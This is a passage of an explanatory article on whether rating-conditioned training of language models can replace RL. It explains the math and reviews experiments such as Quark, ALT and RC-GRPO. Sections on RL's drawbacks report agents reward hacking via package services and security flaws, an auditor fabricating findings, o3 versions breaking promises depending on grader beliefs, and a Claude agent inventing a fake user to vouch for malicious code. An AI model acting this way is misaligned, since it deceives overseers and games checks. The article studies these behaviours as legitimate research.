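# Can asking a language model for highly rated output replace reinforcement learning?

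## The claim, and the two kinds of training it compares

Rating-conditioning and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of getting a language model to produce highly rated text. In rating-conditioning, developers attach a rating from a person, a program or a learned model to each training example. The model learns which text goes with which rating, and a user then supplies a high rating and samples text to match. In RL, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In December 2022, Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that conditioning was better for the language models of the time. Steiner was much less sure about systems that act in the world. RL has since become a standard stage in building leading models, so the argument now goes against common practice.

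### Text as a probability distribution

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if a model assigns 0.2 to "Good" as the first word of an email, and then 0.5 to "morning", it assigns a 0.1 probability that an email opens with "Good morning".

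A language model gets its probabilities from next-token training. An algorithm runs through a huge body of existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6. The penalty is calculated the same way for a clumsy essay as for a good one. A language model that has had only this training is called a base model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a paper by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2026), reports using 45 trillion tokens of text and images for this stage of its model's training.

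Conditioning means restricting a distribution to the cases where something is true, then scaling up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose someone asks a base model to name a bakery, and the model always gives one of four answers. People dislike the first and like the other three.

| Answer | Probability in the base model | Probability given that people like it |
|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0.5 | 0 |
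| Crumb | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Early Rise | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Flour Hour | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Dropping "The Bakery" leaves a total probability of 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 doubles each of the others. "Crumb" was twice as likely as "Flour Hour" before and still is. In general, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{liked}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{liked} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{liked} \mid x)}.$$

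Anyone can work out the restricted distribution by hand when there are four answers. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so rating-conditioning trains the model to learn that distribution from labelled examples. Steiner took the method from the decision transformer, a model that predicts actions from the total reward the user asks for.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

In RL the language model is a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The actions are tokens and the situation is the text so far. Training goes in rounds. The policy samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that answers with high rewards become likelier. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, give the standard objective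 and the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The first expression is the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$'s answers. The second gives a way to raise that average. For each sampled answer, it takes the change in $\theta$ that would make the answer more probable and scales that change by the answer's reward.

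Suppose the bakery model generates "The Bakery" twice, "Crumb" once and "Flour Hour" once. "Crumb" and "Flour Hour" are liked and earn a reward of 1 each, while "The Bakery" is disliked and earns 0. DeepSeek-AI subtracts the average reward within a group of answers to the same prompt, which is 0.5 here. That leaves +0.5 for each liked name and −0.5 for each copy of "The Bakery", so training makes the liked names more likely and "The Bakery" less likely. After many rounds, the model almost never generates "The Bakery".

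What replaces it is less certain. A policy that splits its answers 40/40/20 among the liked names and a policy that always answers "Crumb" both earn an average reward of 1, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer the first.

The two methods also differ in where the training examples come from. Next-token training fits a fixed body of text, with or without ratings attached. In RL the examples are the model's own samples, which change as the model changes. Huang and colleagues class RL as an iterative method because the distribution that training pulls the model towards depends on the current model.

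### Where the reward comes from

For an open-ended request, such as a letter of condolence, no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one, and paying people to grade millions of samples would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. Commonly, they show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit the reward model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the choice. Under the usual formula, a one-point lead means that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. RL then optimises the language model against these predicted ratings. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that it rewards the language model for predicted approval, which can differ from what people actually approve of, and people can approve of answers that aren't good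 for them.

Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason RL became central to models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-AI builds each training task from a problem, an environment to work in and a verification system. For coding, the checks include some that fail at the start and must pass once the work is done, and others that pass at the start and must keep passing. A model can't pass such checks by appealing to a rater's taste, but it can still pass them with faulty work if they miss the errors.

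### The KL penalty

Developers often add a cost for moving away from the base model, or from another reference model such as a lightly trained version of it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $P$ and a reference $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and training changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training instead made the model always answer "yes", the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

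*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) has the resulting objective in its usual form, with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a number $\beta$ that sets the price of each nat:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This separates the two bakery policies, which earn the same plain reward. The 40/40/20 policy is 0.69 nats from the base model, and the policy that always answers "Crumb" is 1.61 nats away. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first scores 0.93 and the second scores 0.84.

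It is fair to ask why the base model should be protected in this way, since next-token training doesn't measure quality. In a comment on Buck's AI Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), LawrenceC answered that the penalty encodes a belief that the base policy is relatively reasonable, without bringing in any values. Another commenter, davidad, noted that the penalty gives no protection when its weight is zero, and that human feedback has no effect on the model when the weight is enormous. Much of the disagreement over how RL behaves is about where the weight, $\beta$, sits between these extremes.

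Next-token training also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Huang and colleagues show that the average next-token penalty equals the divergence of the model from the data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any sentence in the data, so training pushes the model to cover everything people wrote. The RL penalty puts the model first, so leaving answers out adds little to it. If a policy drops answers that made up half of the base model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only 0.69 nats.

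### What Steiner claimed

Steiner's argument starts from the premise that RLHF and conditioning produce different kinds of model. On this account, RLHF produces something like an agent whose world is text. It favours certain courses a text might take and picks tokens that steer towards them. Conditioning leaves the model a predictor of what people write when the result gets a given rating.

The first advantage Steiner drew from this is variety. When the KL penalty is weak, RL removes variation that could affect the reward. The extreme case is mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same output every time. A conditioned model is still trained to match the spread of its training data. Variety is useful to a writer who wants something hard to specify and would like to choose from several attempts, or in a product that offers a few suggestions as the user types.

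A conditioned model should also exploit raters less, provided the user asks for the right score. Human raters have biases, and the highest-scoring answer may be one that plays on them. If one human answer in ten gets 8 out of 10 and one in a million gets a 10, a model asked for an 8 will produce the sort of answer that ordinarily earns an 8. Steiner likened this to quantilization, which means sampling at random from the best-rated fraction of a baseline instead of taking the maximum. Steiner granted that a conditioned model still exploits raters somewhat, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. The policies that get the very highest scores are the source of the problem, whichever method finds them.

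A conditioned model has a harder task than an RL policy because it has to learn what text looks like at each rating, while the policy only has to learn some way of scoring well. Steiner expected this to generally make conditioned models perform worse, but noted that decision transformers had often come fairly close to other methods.

Steiner thought variety is mostly not an advantage for AI that chooses policies to affect the real world. A machine that has to get a parcel across a city needs one route that works, so a wide choice of on-distribution policies, meaning policies reasonably likely under the data the model learned to imitate, seems much less important. Steiner left open that someone might find a use for such a range in alignment work. The argument ends with a forecast that leans towards RLHF. Steiner expected progress on the problems the two methods share to come from models that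 can take feedback on how they generalise, and following such feedback means departing from whatever process produced the training data.

Steiner called this argument a hot take and offered no new experiments to support it. Steiner also conceded that the two methods can be very similar in practice, for instance when developers fine-tune an ordinary base model on text labelled by a learned model of human ratings.

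### Why the question matters in late 2026

DeepSeek-AI describe their recipe for V4.1-Flash as the standard one. The model goes through next-token training, supervised fine-tuning (more next-token training, on example answers), RL, and then a stage in which it learns from other models' judgements of its samples. They scaled up the supply of checkable tasks without changing the algorithms, and training required millions of simultaneous sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which the model works. Scores on coding benchmarks kept rising with the number of RL steps, and any replacement for RL would have to match that improvement.

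The same document describes a drawback of RL. DeepSeek-AI "frequently observe" their agents attempting reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. Some agents obtained answers through the services that supply software packages, and some exploited recently published security flaws. The laboratory responded by tightening the permissions and network rules of each sandbox. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the problem on a smaller scale at Anthropic. They used RL to train a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, and their first two reward designs failed. The auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better.

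*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that aimed only at capabilities. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents saying that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's behavior therefore depended far more on what it believed the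 grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, so the result concerns what capability-focused RL does by itself, and a finished product may behave differently.

Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, raised the concern with a general audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "high", Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. Christiano and the lectures' host, Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it gives a model an incentive to score well and does not teach it to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a UK government evaluation that posted malicious code, met resistance from a human maintainer, and invented a second user to vouch for it. We can't tell from one episode which part of the training was to blame. Christiano does have inside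 knowledge, since he formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

Whether a method can produce useful behaviour and whether it is safer are separate questions, so none of this yet favours conditioning. Steiner's points about variety and performance bear on usefulness, and the point about exploiting raters bears on safety. Safety comparisons also go wrong when the methods reach different levels of performance. In the discussion under Buck's post, Erik Jenner suspected that filtering (generating many answers and keeping the well-rated ones) looks safer than RLHF only because nobody filters hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. Buck held that at a given level of reward, nobody can tell which method does more damage without knowing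 how the overseer's scores and true quality vary together. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that even without a KL penalty, RL and conditioning seemed "quite similar in practice", and he was not sure which way the comparison would go.

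## Training a language model on text labelled with ratings

Several research groups have trained the same language model both with RL and on text labelled with ratings, which provides some evidence on Christiano's suspicion that the two methods give similar results. The results are close for small models, and for qualities that a program can score, such as politeness. There is much less evidence on the long, checkable tasks for which developers now rely on RL.

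### The labelling procedure

A developer first collects answers, usually by sampling them from the model itself, and rates each one with a reward model or some other scorer. The developer then sorts the answers by rating, cuts the sorted list into levels, and writes the level's label in front of every answer in it. Ordinary next-token training on the labelled text follows. With five levels, one line of the training text might read:

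> Rating 5 of 5. A name for a bakery: Early Rise

To get a well-rated name, the user supplies everything up to the colon and lets the model continue:

> Rating 5 of 5. A name for a bakery:

The model learns how often each name follows each label in the training text, without being told that 5 is better than 1. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 names from the bakery model and uses just two labels, high for names people like and low for the rest. About 500 lines have the low label, and all of them contain "The Bakery". Of the roughly 500 with the high label, about 200 contain "Crumb", 200 "Early Rise" and 100 "Flour Hour". A model that predicts these lines as well as possible gives the three names probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the high label, the same as calculating the conditional distribution by hand.

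The same reasoning works for any set of labels. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the general form. Let $P(y \mid x, c)$ be the true distribution of answers to prompt $x$ that earn the label $c$, and let $\pi$ be the model. Then

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x,c) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x,c)\big)\big] \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(y,c)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x,c)\big].$$

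On the left side, the model is chosen to be close to the true distribution for every label, weighted by how often each label occurs. The right side is next-token training on labelled answers. The two agree for the same reason that ordinary next-token training minimises the model's divergence from its data. One weakness is that a label that occurs once in a million lines contributes almost nothing to the average on the left, so the model can be badly wrong about that label while barely increasing the average.

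A simpler alternative is to delete the low-rated lines and train on the rest without labels. In the bakery example, this gives the same 40/40/20 split. Labelling has an advantage only if the low-rated text teaches the model something useful, such as grammar or facts, or if users sometimes want output with a different rating. Whether either is true has to be found by experiment, so filtering is a useful baseline in any test of labelling.

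### From control problems to text

Researchers first used the method to play games and control simulated machines. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down RL, in which the model takes the desired reward as an input and outputs the actions that went with it in past attempts, rather than predicting the reward an action will bring. Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine described reward-conditioned policies in the same year. The approach was attractive because the policy could be trained with a supervised loss. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation and traces its own method back to this work.

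The decision transformer followed in 2021. Lili Chen and colleagues trained a transformer, the network design behind language models, on sequences of returns, situations and actions. The return is the total reward for one attempt, and the label at each step gives the part still to come. If a user asks a game-playing model for 90 points and its first moves earn 10, the next label is 80. An answer to a prompt usually gets a single rating once it is complete, so text needs only one label, at the start.

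Earlier work on language models had used control codes, labels that set the style or content of generated text. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined such labels with the decision transformer's idea and the KL penalty from RLHF.

### Tests against PPO

Quark begins by sampling continuations of many prompts from a pretrained model and sorting them into levels of equal size, each with its own new token as a label. After some training, Quark samples fresh continuations using the top label, adds them to the pool, and sorts the whole pool again. A continuation that was in the top fifth early on can fall to a lower level as better ones arrive, so the top label comes to stand for better and better text. With $p_0$ for the original model, $p_\theta$ for the one in training and $r_k$ for the label of level $k$, the objective is

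$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is next-token training on the labelled pool $\mathcal{D}$, with every level sampled equally often. The second is a KL penalty at each token. The original model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty, so the penalty is large when the trained model gives low probability to tokens that were likely under the original model.

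Lu and colleagues themselves class Quark as an RL algorithm because it keeps sampling from the current model and scoring the results, but it doesn't use RL's usual way of updating the model. Their tests therefore compare two update rules inside a similar loop, and can't show that training on a fixed body of labelled text is enough.

The experiment compared Quark with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard RL algorithm for RLHF. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. It also trains a second network to predict rewards, and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. Both methods started from GPT-2 large and trained on 85,000 prompts chosen because they tend to bring out offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that scores toxicity. In testing, each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. The most toxic of the 25 scored 0.527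 on average for the original GPT-2, 0.218 after PPO and 0.196 after Quark. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to 4.4% with PPO and 3.5% with Quark. Quark's text was also a little more predictable to a larger language model than PPO's, which is a rough sign of fluency.

The human ratings deserve more weight here because Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score. In side-by-side comparisons on prompts like those used in training, people judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. They found Quark's text more fluent in 28% of cases and PPO's in 18%. On creative-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of cases and PPO's in 8%.

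The results for sentiment were similar. Given a negative opening, the model continued positively 46.6% of the time after training with Quark and 43.1% after PPO. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, 27.5% of Quark's continuations stayed positive, against 32.2% of PPO's. Quark did slightly but consistently better than PPO, and it has fewer settings to tune and needs no second network.

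#### Without fresh samples

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed the loop. At Nvidia they took a model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and assembled about 100,000 answers. A third of these came from the model itself and the rest from existing datasets. A reward model scored each answer once, and the researchers rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then trained on this fixed set in three ways:

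- Filtering kept only the answers that scored above zero.
- Reward-weighted regression kept every answer but multiplied its next-token loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ was 5.
- Rating-conditioning, which they call decision-transformer alignment, wrote the numerical score between the instruction and the answer.

At test time, the conditioned model was asked for answers with a score of 5.0, although most training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5. GPT-4 graded all the models' answers out of 10 on two question sets, Vicuna and MT-Bench.

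| Method | Vicuna | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 6.62 | 6.29 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 52.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 89 |
| Rating-conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 730 |

Hu and colleagues call the conditioned model better than PPO in their abstract and comparable to it elsewhere. "Comparable" is fairer, since the conditioned model averaged 7.06 and PPO 7.02, and PPO scored higher on one of the two sets. A human ranking on 100 prompts also put conditioning first and PPO second. The reviewers judged the answers on richness, clarity and friendliness, but did not check whether they were true.

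The other two methods did poorly even though all three used the same data. With $\beta$ at 5, an answer two standard deviations above the mean counts only about 2.2 times as much as one two standard deviations below it, so bad answers still make up much of what reward-weighted regression trains the model to imitate. A conditioned model also learns from the bad answers, but under a different label from the good ones. When asked how to improve one's time management, the same model gave a list of useful steps for a requested score of 5, a short counter-question for 0, and an irrelevant line about writing Python code for −5. Hu and colleagues caution that filtering and reward weighting might have done better with more tuning.

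The eightfold saving in computing time may overstate the advantage of conditioning. PPO had to generate all 100,000 of its training answers, while the offline methods generated a third as many and used existing answers for the rest. Hu and colleagues also say they had not fully optimised the PPO software, which was at an early stage. With better software, conditioning would still save some time because it doesn't have to run four networks together, as PPO does, but the saving could be much smaller.

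#### Words in place of numbers

A language model has to learn in training what a new token or a number means, but a phrase such as "nontoxic" already has a meaning. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used this in ALT (alignment with textual feedback), which follows Quark's loop but labels the five levels from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". In their toxicity test, which reused Quark's set-up, the average score of the worst of 25 continuations fell to 0.082, which they report as a 62% reduction compared with PPO.

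That comparison is uneven because PPO's score of 0.218 comes from the 2022 Quark experiment, and Google had changed Perspective since then. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the old Quark model with the newer version, its score dropped from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score had dropped in the same proportion, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's score would be about 50% lower than PPO's. Comparing ALT's 0.082 with Quark's 0.148 is sounder because both were scored with the same version of Perspective, and it suggests that meaningful labels help a great deal.

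Summarisation is a harder test because a good summary has to be accurate and complete as well as well written. The experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human preferences graded the summaries, and the labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 chose ALT's summaries over those of a publicly released PPO model in 50% of 1,000 comparisons, while Quark's won 36%. ALT's summaries were also shorter, averaging 46 tokens to PPO's 68.

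Quark did not work on this task without a change. The original method sorts the answers to all prompts into levels together. Some posts are probably easier to summarise than others, in which case the top level fills up with summaries of easy posts and the label reflects the post more than the summary. Abadal Lloret and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt separately, and call this step crucial.

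The claim that ALT matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples is based on the number of prompts, which was 19,000 for ALT and 116,000 for PPO. ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, nearly two million over ten rounds, and trained on ten of the 96. Needing fewer prompts saves money if they are expensive to write, but the 20% figure is little help in judging which method is cheaper if the main expense is generating and scoring text.

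In a third experiment, on dialogue, GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the reward model and labelled each reply with one of a few set phrases about helpfulness and harm. During training, replies in the best category rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by 50%. The final model produced fewer harmful replies than one trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The experiment did not include a PPO model.

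### Conditioning on written criticism

ALT's labels were phrases from a fixed list. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also tried labelling each summary with free-form criticism written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model trained this way did no better than the one it started from, and won only 33% of comparisons with PPO. They suspect the criticism was unreliable, because they found cases where GPT-3.5-Turbo gave contradictory criticism of the same summary.

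Luo and colleagues had better results a year later with a stronger critic. They argue for written feedback because reducing it to a single number loses information. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8, though they call for different changes. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, uses the criticism itself as the label. At test time the user puts a favourable review before the question, such as one calling the answer accurate, clear and concise, and the model writes an answer to fit the review.

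Training has two stages. In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answers each mathematics problem eight times. The researchers drop problems it got all right or all wrong, and pick one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano reviews both answers, and the model trains on each answer paired with its review. In the online stage, the researchers give the model a favourable review before it answers each new problem. GPT-5-nano then reviews the answer, and its review replaces the favourable one before the model trains on the pair. If the model produces a muddled solution after the words "clear and correct", it learns to associate that solution with a bad review.

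The two baselines were rejection sampling, which trains only on the model's correct answers, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an RL algorithm that has no second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Training | Mathematics, average of five benchmarks | General reasoning, average of three |
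|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline, conditioning did slightly worse than keeping only the correct answers. Almost all of its gain in mathematics came from the online stage, in which the model learns from its own fresh attempts, as it would in RL. Its final scores were level with GRPO's, and its lead of 0.3 points in mathematics is too small to mean much. GRPO was ahead on two of the five benchmarks. The settings mattered more than the method. With the default settings that Luo and colleagues used for their other experiments, the feedback-conditional policy reached only 35.3.

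In mathematics, GRPO is strongest when a program checks the final answer. Luo and colleagues instead trained it on GPT-5-nano's scores so that both methods would learn from the same source. That is a reasonable control, but it means they have shown only that conditioning matches RL with a model as judge. Whether it can match RL with checked answers remains open. Their conditioning method also relied partly on checked answers, since they used correctness to choose the offline data.

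The trained model's answers depended strongly on the label in the prompt. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable review before the question and 17.1% with a damning one. A review that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of solutions containing code to 74%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen scored about 77% whichever review it received, so the training caused this sensitivity.

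When favourable reviews praised concision, the model wrote shorter answers, which GPT-5-nano's reviews then praised for being concise. Over successive rounds the answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. After Luo and colleagues removed reviews that mentioned length, answers grew longer, as they do under GRPO. A developer who conditions on free text still has to choose carefully what to ask for. The quality of the criticism mattered less than one might expect. With casual comments in the style of an ordinary user, the model scored 2.5 points lower than with professional-sounding reviews, but still 5.8 points above its starting point.

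*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, includes this approach among the ways of using language as feedback and orders training methods by how much of the feedback they keep. Feedback-conditioned training is at one end because it keeps the whole criticism, and methods that reduce a judgement to one number are at the other. Keeping more information helps only if the information is right, as ALT's failure with free-form criticism suggests.

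### Reward labels for agents that use tools

An agent that books a trip or edits a set of files has to make many tool calls in the right order, and often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. GRPO can stall on such tasks. It gives answer $j$ in a group the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $R_j$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of four succeed, the successes get about +1 and the failures about −1. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often to a model fine-tuned only on perfect demonstrations, because it tends to do the same thing every time.

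Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use reward labels to keep the attempts different. They first fine-tune a model on a mixture of successful and failed attempts, each with a label for high or low reward. During RL they give each attempt in a group a label at random, so that some attempts aim at success and others at failure. For a group of $G$ attempts, with a share $p$ of high labels and a gap of $d$ between the average rewards under the two labels, they prove that the expected variance within a group is at least

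$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

The bound is 0.14 for eight attempts, half of them labelled high, with success rates of 90% and 10% under the two labels. Rewards of 0 and 1 can give at most 0.25. After training, the user always supplies the high label.

The test was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks both the final state of the environment and whether the agent made the necessary calls.

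| Fine-tuning before RL | Form of RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO with labels | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with labels | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The best closed model that Zhong and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 61.25% with no training on the benchmark. For Qwen, the fine-tuning data mattered more than the form of RL. Replacing the perfect demonstrations with labelled ones of mixed quality raised the score after plain GRPO by 25 points, and using the labels during RL added another 11.25. Labels did not help Qwen if they had been absent from its fine-tuning data. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 80 tasks, in which case the 11.25-point gain would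 be nine tasks and the corresponding gain for Llama would be two.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Late in training, the gap between the best and worst advantage in a group was 3.58 with labels and 3.46 without, a small difference to account for nine tasks. The 25-point gain could also have come from either the labels or the failures in the mixed data.

Zhong and colleagues had a model trained on labelled attempts and could have asked it for high reward before doing any RL, but their results don't include that score. It would have been the most useful result for judging whether asking for high reward can replace RL. Their results do show that labels can make RL work better, which suggests that rating-conditioning could help prepare a model for RL.

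### Labels from the start of training

All these methods begin with a model that has already learned to produce the unwanted text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead put the labels into the original training data. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The aims were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal details such as telephone numbers, and to write Python code that follows Python's official style guide.

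Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains how to sample from a model trained on text with tags scattered through it. The user gives the model a "good" tag to start from. For the first two tasks, the sampler sets the probability of both tags to zero after that, so that the model can't switch to "bad" halfway through. For code, the sampler blocks only the "bad" tag and lets the model write "good" before each new line.

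Tagging cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. The researchers tried four other ways of using the same ratings, including filtering out low-scoring documents, reward-weighted regression and a refinement of it that weights text by its advantage. They measured general ability by how closely each model's text distribution matched that of GPT-3 or, for code, a related OpenAI model. On toxicity, tagging gave the lowest score and lost the least general ability. Filtering was the closest competitor and beat tagging on code style, but on two of the three tasks it lost more general ability than any other method. That loss supports the idea that a model can learn something useful from text it should not imitate. But filtering did better than tagging when the test was whether code solved a problem.

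Labels worked better the earlier they were added in training. A model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 for producing personal details, where lower is better. Adding the labels only for the second half of training gave 0.0018, and adding them only for the last tenth gave 0.0023. Early labels also made the model more resistant to adversarial prompts. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would draw out personal details, and after ten rounds the model with labels throughout did about as badly as the model with late labels did after one. Both models' scores kept rising with every round, so neither was safe.

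Tagging beat both reward-weighted regression and its refinement, which are forms of offline RL, meaning RL on a fixed set of data. The paper leaves out RL on the model's own samples. The researchers explain in a footnote that they tried it with a KL penalty during fine-tuning, but the results couldn't compete with supervised fine-tuning. An RL run that fails on a very small model may just be badly tuned, so this is weak evidence in favour of tagging. Google used tagging at a larger scale, and Korbak and colleagues note that its PaLM 2 model got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the training data.

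Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a related method to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for safety and inserted a warning tag at about 5% of positions in the unsafe passages, leaving safe text untagged. During generation, the program calculates how likely the warning tag is to be the next token after each of several candidate continuations. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and picks the most probable of the rest. The user can therefore only steer away from a bad rating, not request an unusually high one.

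The tag was one of several changes to the data, and Maini and colleagues tested them in turn. Every model had safety training after pretraining, and almost none complied with harmful requests afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics, which should have nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
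|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made things worse, perhaps because a model that has never been trained on unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. Adding the tags more than halved the rate that remained after the other changes. Timing mattered, as it did in Korbak's experiments. When the researchers introduced the tags only during the later instruction training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They compared the tagged model only with supervised safety training, so it is still unknown whether it would resist harmful requests better than a model trained with RLHF.

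### Where a fair comparison is missing

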